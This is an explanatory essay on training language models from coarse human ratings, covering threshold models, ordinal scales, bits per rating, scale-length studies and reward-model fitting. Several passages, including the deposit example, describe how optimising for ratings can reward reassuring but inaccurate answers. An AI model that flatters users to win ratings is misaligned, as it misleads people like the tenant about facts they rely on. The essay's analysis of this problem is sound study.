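# Learning from coarse human ratings, and when optimising for them pleases the rater instead

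## What does a rating on a short scale record, and how does it train a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot define a good output. For example, no formula can identify a helpful answer to a legal question, but as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The judgements are mostly crude, such as a thumbs up or down, one to five stars, or a click on the better of two answers. Developers use a large number of them to build an automatic scorer, then train the system to produce answers that score well.

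Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit to pay for repainting. When prompted to rate the answer from 1 to 5, she gives it a 4. Her impression was presumably more detailed, for example that the answer was clear, friendly and a little long, but the developer receives only the 4.

### From impression to number

Statisticians describe this step with a *threshold model*. The rater has an inner evaluation of the answer, the *latent score*, which can take any value on a continuous scale and which nobody else observes. Mood, attention and plain chance add some noise to it. The rater gives rating $k$ when latent score plus noise falls between threshold $k-1$ and threshold $k$:

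$$\text{rating} = k \quad \text{if} \quad \tau_{k-1} < s + \varepsilon \le \tau_k$$

Here $s$ is the latent score, $\varepsilon$ the noise, and the $\tau$s the thresholds. The outermost two thresholds are minus and plus infinity, so a five-point scale has four finite thresholds. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies this model to ratings of chatbot-style outputs, using normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1.

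*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) shows how to estimate thresholds from a set of ratings. If 10% of the ratings are 1s, the first threshold is −1.28, the point with 10% of the normal curve below it. If another 15% are 2s, the second threshold is −0.67, the 25% point. (Statistical software estimates the thresholds together with everything else, but the idea is the same.) If we extend the paper's example with 35% 3s, 25% 4s and 15% 5s, the other two thresholds are 0.25 and 1.04. We call an answer that gets these ratings ordinary and set its latent score to 0. An answer one unit better then gets the ratings in the last column.

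| Rating | Latent score plus noise | Ordinary answer ($s=0$) | Better answer ($s=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −1.28 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | −1.28 to −0.67 | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | −0.67 to 0.25 | 35% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.25 to 1.04 | 25% | 29% |
| 5 | above 1.04 | 15% | 48% |

The tenant's 4 is weak evidence on its own. An ordinary answer gets a 4 a quarter of the time, and a clearly better answer gets one only slightly more often. The rating also depends on her own thresholds for each score. A more generous person with the same impression would have given a 5, and she may grow stricter over the months.

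### Order without distances

A rating of this kind is *ordinal*, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 by an unknown amount. *Cardinal* information would include the amounts, so differences could be compared and added. Syiem and Velloso point out that the labels 1 to 5 could be replaced by the letters A to E, or by the numbers 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing any information. A rater may readily give a 4 rather than a 3 but save the 5 for something exceptional. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which deals with scoring language models, also warns that the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

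The thresholds in the table show the problem with averages. When the latent score rises from 0 to 1, the average rating rises from 3.2 to 4.2. When the latent score rises by the same amount again, the average only reaches 4.8, because ratings can't go above the top of the scale. People average star ratings anyway. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests treated ordinal data as if the steps were equal. Some statisticians defend the practice when the average covers several related questions. But they report broad agreement against it for a single question, which is all that users are asked in a chat window.

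The threshold model recovers distances, but only in units of noise, so their accuracy depends on the assumed distribution of the noise.

### What the rater likes and what the rater would endorse

The latent score, which has so far stood in for quality, can differ from it. Suppose the tenant's lease allows the landlord to deduct the cost of repainting. One answer tells her so and explains what she can still claim. Another assures her that the whole deposit is hers and that the landlord is behaving disgracefully. She may well rate the second answer higher, and that rating would correctly record which one she likes better. But with the lease in front of her and time to think, she would want the accurate answer. A person's *underlying preference* is what they would endorse about an output, given the relevant facts and time to judge. *Rater bias* is a systematic gap between the latent score and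 the underlying preference.

We can write the latent score as $s = u + b$, where $u$ is the underlying preference and $b$ is the bias. An indulgent answer with $u=0$ and $b=1$ and an honest answer with $u=1$ and $b=0$ both produce exactly the ratings in the last column of the table. Averaging a hundred independent ratings cuts the random error to a tenth of what it is for one. But if the other raters share the tenant's bias towards good news, averaging leaves $b$ unchanged, and the developer gets a more precise estimate of $u + b$ rather than of $u$. Coarseness is a separate problem. It comes from recording a continuous score in only five categories, and a better scale or a better statistical model can partly correct it.

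How far raters' verdicts depart from what they would endorse has to be measured, and much of the case that they do depart rests on general psychology. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that the known biases of human judgement probably affect raters too, and lead them to verdicts they would not endorse on deeper reflection. For instance, a tired rater may default to preferring longer responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that research on annotators has often found structure in their disagreements, not just noise.

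Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give some direct evidence that inconsistency in ratings is not pure noise. They removed the raters who answered most inconsistently from two datasets of human feedback. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been pure noise, removing those raters should have left the averages roughly unchanged. The remaining raters may still have been wrong, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will rate consistently while judging something narrower than the developer meant.

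Ghafouri and colleagues also raise the more basic worry that there may be no latent score to measure. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 work on political surveys, in which people asked the same question months apart gave close to random answers. They grant that this is less likely when one of two concrete answers is plainly better. The worry is more serious for contested questions of value, where people may be making up a view on the spot.

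### Rating one answer, choosing between two, grading the difference

The chat window could show the tenant two answers and ask which she prefers, instead of asking her for a number. Lambert describes these comparisons as the common basis for training, with single ratings more often kept as extra information. Comparisons appeal because the rater no longer needs a private standard for what deserves a 4. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and are more consistent.

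A choice between two answers does not show whether either is good. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person comparing two poor options cannot mark both as bad. In the paper's experiments, people also found comparing more demanding and more frustrating than rating. They were judging recorded behaviour, not text, so it is unclear how far this finding applies to chatbots.

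In a *graded comparison*, the rater says which answer is better and by how much, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Lambert gives examples of a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. The grades are still ordinal, because the scale doesn't define how many "slightly betters" make one "significantly better". The threshold model fits them too, but the thresholds now divide the difference between two latent scores. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train on graded comparisons in this way and present it as the first principled treatment for the purpose. The statistics are much older. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, traces a version with ties to Rao and Kupper in 1967. Developers have often discarded the grades. Lambert reports that in the early work with the eight-point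 scale, the training step used only which answer won.

For a plain choice between answers A and B, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Each answer has a score $r$, and only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. This is the threshold model again, with a single threshold at a score difference of zero and a slightly different curve for the noise. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, so the model has no zero point at which answers start to be good, as White and colleagues complain.

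### The training loop

A chatbot produces too many answers in training for people to rate them all, so developers fit a *reward model* to score them instead. This is usually a language model altered to output a single number. Developers fit it by adjusting it to make the judgements people gave as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry or a threshold model. It can then score answers that no person has seen.

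The model learns to predict the latent score, including any bias in it. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, lists what goes into that one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, but also the annotator's psychology and the interface.

The chatbot in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage in plain terms. The model writes answers to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less so. Left to itself this process would chase whatever the reward model happens to score highest, including odd outputs unlike anything that people judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Shapira,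 Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$'s answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and is zero if it has not moved. $\beta$ sets the *optimisation pressure*. A larger $\beta$ means a smaller penalty for moving the same distance.

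The exact solution to this problem is a policy that multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward comes up 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$. These percentages are the same whether the accurate answer about the deposit or the indulgent one has the higher reward.

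A cruder method is *best-of-N*, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers optimises harder for the reward. Developers also tend to repeat the whole process of collecting judgements and training, because judgements are most useful when they are of answers from the current family of models. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

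### Who does the rating

According to Lambert, most of the human data used to train well-known chatbots comes from professional workforces. A developer contracts with a data company, agrees on detailed written instructions, and receives batches of judgements every week. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs about $500,000.

Annotators' working conditions can vary even within one project. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed 7 internal annotators and 40 from an outside firm as they worked with a system that answers from retrieved documents. The internal group earned an hourly wage and could question the researchers directly. The outside group received feedback through an intermediary and was paid per accepted conversation, which gave them a reason to guess what the client would accept.

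A paid annotator also judges on another person's behalf. An annotator rating an answer to the tenant's question may have guidelines and time to look up the law, and has no deposit at stake, but has not seen the lease. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and mentions afterwards that it should be vegan. Only the user could have marked the first recipe down for not being vegan.

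End users know what they wanted from a conversation, and they choose when to rate it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. These reactions are concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them to close a chat warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, reports that users similarly press the thumbs-up button at the end of a conversation, when exchanging thanks and good wishes, and often don't rate early messages that only ask for clarification. If the chatbot had begun by asking the tenant what her lease says about repainting, that question would quite likely have received no rating.

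## How much information does one rating carry, and does a finer scale carry more?

A thumbs up or down carries at most one *bit* of information, the most that the answer to a yes-or-no question can convey. A scale with $K$ categories can carry at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 1 for thumbs, 2.3 for five stars, 3.3 for ten points and 6.6 for a hundred. The same limit applies to choices between outputs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a short proof that picking one of $N$ fixed candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits about whatever guided the pick. A click on the better of two answers therefore carries at most one bit, and a pick from eight answers carries at most three.

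Bits measure how far a rating narrows down the possibilities, not how much those possibilities matter. A single click may distinguish a good answer from a disastrous one, and the same paper notes that a few bits of selection can correspond to a large difference in score.

### Why real ratings fall below the ceiling

A rating could reach the ceiling only if people used every category equally often and chance played no part in which one they picked.

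In practice ratings are often lopsided, which reduces the information each one carries. The average information in a rating is its *entropy*, $H(R) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of ratings in category $k$. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that a pass-or-fail training reward carries 1 bit when half the attempts pass, about 0.81 when a quarter pass and about 0.54 when one in eight passes. By the same formula, if a chatbot gets nine thumbs up for every thumbs down, each rating carries at most 0.47 bits on average. Longer scales have this problem too. Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, mention that YouTube replaced its five stars with thumbs after finding that two, three and four stars together made up only 5% of ratings.

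Noise takes away much more. *Mutual information* measures how much one quantity tells us about another, on average. For a latent score $S$ and a rating $R$ it is

$$I(S;R) = H(R) - H(R \mid S)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about what the rating will be. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the latent score, and it comes entirely from noise.

The tenant's five-point scale shows how large the second term can be. Suppose she is equally likely to receive the ordinary answer or the one that is a unit better, and her ratings follow the percentages given earlier. The entropy of her rating is then 2.09 bits, of which 1.95 remain once we know which answer she received. Her rating therefore carries 0.14 bits of information about the answer, though a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating with its threshold halfway between the two answers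 would carry 0.11 bits. Both figures are low partly because the two answers are hard to tell apart. A rating carries more information when the answers vary more widely in quality.

### Rating the same film twice

The mutual information between people's preferences and their ratings is hard to measure outside an invented example, because nobody can observe a preference directly. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, found a way to measure it for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They define a preference as a tendency to behave consistently as if one placed value on something, and they call this mutual information *preference bits*.

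Their method needs two ratings of the same item by the same person. Call the preference $\pi$ and the ratings $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the ratings have nothing in common except the preference behind them, then whatever $R_1$ tells us about $R_2$ must come by way of $\pi$. A theorem called the *data processing inequality* says that information cannot grow as it passes along such a chain, so

$$I(R_1;R_2) \le I(R;\pi)$$

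We can calculate the left-hand side just by counting how often each pair of ratings occurs. It is a lower bound on the right-hand side, the quantity we want.

For films, Kluver and colleagues obtained 0.423 bits on a 2-point scale, 0.825 on a 6-point scale and 0.813 on a 10-point scale. The 2-point figure is about what two ratings of the same film would share if a person gave thumbs up and thumbs down equally often and repeated their own verdict 86% of the time. Moving from two points to six nearly doubled the information, but moving to ten added none. In simulations of the model, extra options also added bits until the information reached a limit. Noisier ratings carried fewer bits.

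The film ratings came from an experiment that Dan Cosley and colleagues had published in 2003 for another purpose. According to *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems* (Cena, Gena and colleagues, 2017), users of the site MovieLens had already rated the films on its own five-point scale, then re-rated them on the three new ones. The first rating in each pair was therefore presumably on a different scale from the second. The inequality still holds in that case, but the comparison is less clean. Kluver and colleagues describe a better experiment, which would split users between rating interfaces and have them rate the same films twice, some time apart. In 2012 they reported that no one had run it.

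The method also assumes that the ratings are independent once we know the preference, and that the preference stays the same between them. The figures will be too high if people remember their first rating and repeat it, and too low if their tastes change.

Even when both assumptions hold, the figures are lower bounds, and the true values can be much higher. For example, if preferences and noise both followed a normal curve and people could rate to any number of decimal places, two ratings that shared 0.82 bits with each other would each share about 1.25 bits with the preference. A higher bound for one scale is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the scale carries more information.

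For RLHF, the definition of preference matters more than any of this. Preference bits measure how much information a rating gives about the latent score, so a tenant's consistent liking for reassuring answers counts as preference information.

A longer scale also takes longer to use, so Kluver and colleagues calculated bits per second, using speeds from Sparling and Sen, who had timed people rating films. They got about 0.108 bits per second for the 2-point scale and 0.188 for the 10-point scale. The 10-point figure implies 4.3 seconds per rating. That speed must be an estimate, because Sparling and Sen timed five stars at 4.1 seconds and a 100-point slider at 5.1 seconds but did not time a 10-point scale. Even at 7 seconds per rating, the 10-point scale would still carry more bits per second than the 2-point scale.

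Finally, Kluver and colleagues measured how much people can learn about their own preferences from a recommender's predictions. They used Jester, a different public dataset, and varied the scales of both the input ratings and the predictions. Finer prediction scales helped up to a limit set by the input scale. Ten-point input gave the most useful predictions, and thumbs-style input gave the least useful. All the predictions carried less than about a quarter of a bit, well below what a person's own rating of a film carries.

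### How much a short scale loses in principle

The film data reflect both what a scale can record and how people use it. The threshold model isolates what the scale can record.

Suppose many people rate one answer and the developer knows their thresholds. *Fisher information* measures how precisely the ratings determine the latent score $s$. With many ratings, the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the total Fisher information. If each rater could report the exact sum of the latent score and noise with standard deviation 1, each report would contribute one unit of information. A category contributes less because it gives only the range in which that sum falls.

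The probability of a rating in category $k$ is the area under the normal curve between two thresholds:

$$P_k(s) = \Phi(\tau_k - s) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - s)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the area to the left of $x$. A category is informative to the extent that its probability changes when $s$ changes. The rate of change is $\phi(\tau_{k-1}-s) - \phi(\tau_k - s)$, where $\phi$ is the height of the curve. The Fisher information in one rating is the sum of the squared rates of change, each divided by the probability of its category:

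$$J(s) = \sum_k \frac{[\phi(\tau_{k-1}-s) - \phi(\tau_k-s)]^2}{P_k(s)}$$

For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, the best place for the single threshold is at $s$. Each category then has probability 1/2, and the height of the curve at the threshold is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Each term is $(1/2\pi)/(1/2) = 1/\pi$, and their sum is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. So a thumbs rating can carry at most about 64% of the information in an exact report.

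Longer scales need a computer search for the best thresholds. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, did this search for an engineering problem: rounding a normally distributed signal to a few levels with the smallest average squared error. The best level for each range is the average of the signal within it. The variance that remains after rounding is then the same sum as $J(s)$, so the share of Fisher information kept is one minus Max's error. In statistics, Cox (1957) asked how to condense measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, notes that this is the same minimisation.

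| Categories | Best thresholds, measured from $s$ | Information kept | Ratings needed to match 100 exact reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% | 123 |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 88% | 113 |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 92% | 109 |
| 7 | ±0.28, ±0.87, ±1.61 | 96% | 105 |
| 10 | 0, ±0.40, ±0.83, ±1.33, ±1.97 | 98% | 102 |

Going from two categories to three recovers nearly half of the information lost by a thumbs up or down, while going from five to ten recovers only 6 percentage points. The exact thresholds matter little as long as some lie below the score and some above it. With five levels, Max's best evenly spaced ones lose only a fraction of a percentage point more than his best levels of any spacing. The tenant's uneven thresholds from the earlier table keep 91% of the information for an ordinary answer.

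A rating carries much less information when the answer lies far from the scale's thresholds. A thumb keeps 64% of the information for an answer right at its threshold, 44% for an answer one unit better and 13% for an answer two units better. The tenant's five-point scale keeps 80% and 48% for the last two answers. This probably helps explain why the film data showed a bigger gain from finer scales than the table does. Films differ in appeal by much more than the noise in one person's ratings, so few sit right at the border between thumbs up and thumbs down.

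More categories aren't always better. A generous rater might have four thresholds spaced half a unit apart, from 1 to 2.5 units below an ordinary answer. This rater gives the ordinary answer a 5 about 84% of the time, and the five-point scale keeps only 47% of the information, less than a thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating with a well-placed threshold. In simple models where people convert a hundred-point impression into one of a few options, extra options also don't always reduce the error, and sometimes two are best.

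### What people do with longer scales

The calculations assume that a person's ratings are equally noisy however many options the scale has. Psychologists have tested this assumption for about a century, mostly by asking people the same questions twice.

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on eleven scales. Ten of these had from 2 to 11 points, and for the eleventh, people wrote down a number from 0 to 100. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

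The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.88 on the 2-point scale, 0.86 at 3 points and 0.91 at 5. It peaked at 0.94 at 8 and 9 points and was 0.90 at 101. The correlation was significantly lower on the 2-point scale than on scales with 6 to 10 points, and significantly lower at 101 points than at 8 or 9. To check validity, the researchers also correlated the ratings with each person's overall score for the shop or restaurant. This correlation was 0.83 at 2 points, 0.87 at 5 and 0.89 at 101, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

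Scales of two to four points did worst, as the threshold model predicts, and the gains stopped at about seven points. The size of the differences is harder to interpret. Preston and Colman point out that ratings on a short scale vary less, which lowers correlations however consistent people really are. Their respondents also answered essentially the same question eleven times in one sitting. The earlier studies they review disagree widely. A 1971 comparison of scales with 2 to 19 points found no effect on reliability or validity, while a 1960 analysis recommended more than 20 categories. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, recommended between four and seven categories and found little gain from adding more.

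This advice may not carry over to AI raters, which developers also use. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), language models reported their confidence on scales of different lengths, and a scale of 21 levels worked best. The paper contrasts this with the 5 to 7 levels usually recommended for people. It suggests that people are limited by tiredness, whereas a model's numbers depend partly on which numbers were common in its training text.

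The evidence on how people feel about short scales is clearer than the statistical evidence. Preston and Colman's respondents scored each scale out of 100 for how well it let them express themselves, giving the 2-point scale 18, the 5-point scale 64 and the 101-point scale 79. They ranked the scales in the opposite order for speed, giving the 2-point scale 87 and the 101-point scale 71.

Sparling and Sen measured how long people took to rate items with a single "like" button, thumbs, five stars and a 100-point slider. In their online survey, 348 people gave 12,847 ratings of films they remembered and product reviews they had to read on the page.

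| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per review | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like button | 3.1 | 13.6 | 2.8 |
| Thumbs | 3.9 | 15.5 | 3.5 |
| Five stars | 4.1 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| 100-point slider | 5.1 | 17.1 | 2.6 |

The difference between thumbs and five stars was not statistically significant. Rating a chatbot's answer is more like rating a review than a film because reading takes most of the time, so an extra second spent choosing a number matters little. Mixed verdicts took longer than extreme ones, with a three-star review taking about 2.5 seconds longer to rate than a one-star review.

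More elaborate questions can also reduce the total time people spend answering. *Beyond Labels* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a program which words express positive or negative feelings. People either labelled one word at a time, which took 4.4 seconds and can give at most 1 bit, or picked a word from a list of four and labelled it, which took 6.5 seconds and can give about 3 bits. To reach 75% accuracy, the program needed 1,310 of the simpler answers, or about 95 minutes of human time, compared with 468 of the richer ones, or about 51 minutes.

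A scale can also fail because people see it and don't use it. Sparling and Sen's participants rated 73.9% of the items they saw with thumbs, 69.5% with stars and 67.9% with the slider. Under the threshold model, in the case most favourable to thumbs, it takes about 1.44 times as many thumbs ratings as five-star ratings to convey the same amount of information, but thumbs produced only 1.06 times as many here. However, these people had volunteered for a survey about rating. Chatbot users are much less willing to rate, and Han and colleagues found that only about one message in a thousand got a reaction at Meta. When so few people respond, a simpler button might easily increase the number of ratings by half.

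Peska (2022), in *The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance*, examined the trade-off between finer ratings and more ratings by varying both the fineness of the scale and the assumed chance that a user would give a rating. Coarser ratings made some recommendation algorithms worse at ranking items, but in most cases even a small drop in the number of ratings did more damage. Peska concludes that companies are right to prefer simple schemes that more people will use.

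This is consistent with the finding that a finer rating contains more information. A recommender learns from ratings of many items by many people, and precise ratings of some items can't make up for having no ratings of others. A reward model also needs judgements on a wide range of prompts, so the result plausibly also applies to chatbot users. It applies less to paid annotators, who have to rate whatever the developer gives them. A five- or seven-point scale takes them a second or so longer and has no obvious effect on how much data they provide.

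### Grading comparisons more finely

Graded comparisons raise the same question, and developers still discard much of the grading. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) finds that many of the major open RLHF projects reduce the grades to two or three levels before training the reward model. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators rated the better answer on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta merged the top two grades for part of the training and discarded comparisons with the other two.

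To show what this wastes, Liu and colleagues turn each judgement into a number between 0 and 1. A plain win for answer A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a plain loss as 0, with "slightly better" judgements in between. The reward model then learns to predict each number as if it were the probability that A wins.

The only assumption about the raters is that their average label for a pair of answers, A and B, equals the share of the whole population that prefers A, whichever scale they use. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With win-or-lose labels, 80% of annotators must answer 1 and 20% must answer 0. If ties are allowed and count as 0.5, one possibility is that 60% answer 1 and 40% call it a tie, which averages 0.8. On a five-level scale that includes 0.8, every annotator could give that label. Across these three cases, the variance of the labels falls from 0.16 to 0.06 to 0, while the average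 stays at 0.8.

Because the average is assumed to stay the same, all these scales would lead to the same reward model if data were unlimited. Coarseness then acts as another source of noise, which more judgements can overcome. Finer labels help when data are limited, as Liu and colleagues prove using *Rademacher complexity*. To calculate it, one gives every training example a random plus or minus sign, then measures how closely the errors of the best-matching model of a given type can follow those signs. A high value means that the models can fit noise easily, so good performance on the training data is weak evidence of good performance on new data.

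By their theorem, a set of labels that is an averaged version of another has a Rademacher complexity no higher than the other's. A win-or-lose label is like a finer label followed by a weighted coin toss, in which the annotator's 0.8 becomes a 1 with probability 80% and a 0 otherwise. Removing the toss removes some of the noise that a model could fit. Any finer scale that meets the assumption is therefore at least as good as win-or-lose labels by this measure. The theorem does not give the size of any improvement or guarantee that seven levels beat five.

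Liu and colleagues measured the size of the effect by training two small language models, from the Llama and Gemma families, as reward models. They tested the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training dataset and on a separate benchmark of less familiar material. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, separate benchmark | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, separate benchmark |
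|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On the same dataset, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On the separate benchmark, allowing ties adds more than 3 percentage points for both models. Moving from three levels to five adds 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. The threshold table shows roughly the same pattern, where the third category gave the biggest gain.

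A further experiment held the number of comparisons at about 32,000 and varied the share of ties. On the same dataset, making a quarter of them ties improved accuracy by about one percentage point for both models. On the separate benchmark it helped Gemma but made no real difference to Llama. When every comparison was a tie, both reward models were useless, because giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly.

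The labels in these experiments came from a larger reward model, not from people. Liu and colleagues converted the model's scores into probabilities and then into random labels with exactly the right average, which guaranteed that the data met the assumption of unbiased grading. The results therefore show how much finer grades help if people use them without bias, but they don't show whether people actually use them that way.

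Graded labels can break the assumption that the average label equals the share of people who prefer A. Suppose everyone thinks A is slightly better than B. The average label should be 1, since 100% of people prefer A, but every annotator answers "slightly better", which is scored as 0.75, so the average is 0.75. This happens because the grade records how strongly each person prefers A, not how many people do. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer this answer. That would give the label a definite meaning, but annotators would then have to predict other people's preferences instead of judging the answer themselves.

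Psychometric research gives further reason for doubt, since the scale itself can change people's ratings. Cena and colleagues report that when people rated the same item on different scales in an earlier experiment, 40% of the ratings differed considerably from what simple proportion would predict. In one study they review, 137 people rated their happiness on four scales. After conversion to a common range, the average was higher on the 11-point scale than on the 4- and 7-point scales, but not the 5-point one. Another study found that adding a neutral midpoint led to fewer extreme answers and more agreement. The evidence is mixed, though, because some researchers converted between 5-, 7- and 10- or 11-point scales with a simple adjustment.

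These studies concern single ratings of films, moods and opinions, and some of the distortions would do less harm when people compare two answers. For example, people tend to favour the left-hand end of a scale, but this bias cancels out if the developer shows each answer on the left half the time. Swapping sides does not correct a reluctance to use the extremes. Suppose 95% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but annotators with a five-level scale hold back and their labels average 0.8. A Bradley–Terry reward model will learn to score A 1.4 above B, when the true gap is 2.9. It still ranks A first, but if people hold back mainly on the clearest cases, it underrates large differences relative to small ones. More labels on the same scale would not correct this, although a model that estimated the thresholds between levels might.

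There is still little direct evidence on how scale length affects human ratings of AI outputs. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the scores that people and language models gave the same outputs on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The tasks included summarising, following instructions and judging toxicity. Only the range changed in the instructions, and people could use fractions, so even the shortest scale was not really coarse. People and models agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale, which is useful to a developer who wants to replace some human ratings with automatic ones. But this doesn't show which scale best captures what the people wanted, because a person and a model can agree closely when a flattering answer leads both to the same mistake.

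## How is a reward learned from ratings?

A reward model learns from human ratings to score outputs that nobody has rated. To train one, a developer must decide how to interpret the ratings, for example whether a 4 lies halfway between a 3 and a 5. Different interpretations can produce different rewards from the same ratings.

Much of the research on single ratings uses simulated robots rather than chatbots. The simulator has a hand-written reward, such as distance covered, which researchers can hide from the robot during training and then use to check what it learned. People rate a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, usually shown as a short video. The reward model scores each step, and the sum of these scores is the trajectory's *return*. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a trajectory is a whole answer.

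### Regression: taking the numbers at face value

The simplest method treats the rating as a measurement and trains the model to predict it with the smallest squared error:

$$L = (r(y) - \text{rating})^2$$

If an answer has several ratings, the best prediction is their average, so the learned reward has all the faults of an average. For example, the tenant's average ratings flatten out near the top of the scale, so regression gives the step from one to two units above ordinary only about 60% as much reward as the step from ordinary to one unit above. More ratings won't change that. The flattening does little harm in the middle of the scale, where the step from one unit below ordinary to ordinary raises the average by 1.1, nearly the same as the step from ordinary to one unit above.

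The numbers assigned to the rating categories can also affect which answer scores higher. Suppose everyone gives one answer a 4, while half the raters give another answer a 3 and half give it a 5. With the usual labels of 1 to 5, both answers average 4. If we relabel the five categories 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, which keeps their order, the first answer averages 16 and the second 24, even though no rater has changed their mind.

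Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, take the logarithm of the ratings before the regression, which shrinks the steps between high ratings. They do this because a robot that has just started learning earns mostly low ratings, and such lopsided data can make training unstable. But taking the logarithm also makes an assumption about how far apart the ratings are, and we can't tell from the ratings whether that assumption is better than using them unchanged.

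### Rating-based reinforcement learning: sorting returns into classes

White and colleagues' method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), treats each rating as the name of a class instead of assigning it a number.

The reward model first predicts a return for every rated trajectory, and the method rescales these returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then places boundaries between the classes to match how often the person used each rating. If the person called 20 of 100 clips "bad", the first boundary goes between the 20th and 21st lowest predicted returns. Finally, it calculates the probability that a trajectory with rescaled return $R$ belongs to class $i$:

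$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(R - B_i)(R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R - B_j)(R - B_{j+1})}}$$

$B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class, and $k$ controls how sharply the probabilities change. If $R$ lies between the two boundaries, the product in the numerator is negative, so the exponent is positive and class $i$ gets the highest probability. Training adjusts the rewards to maximise the probability of the classes the person chose.

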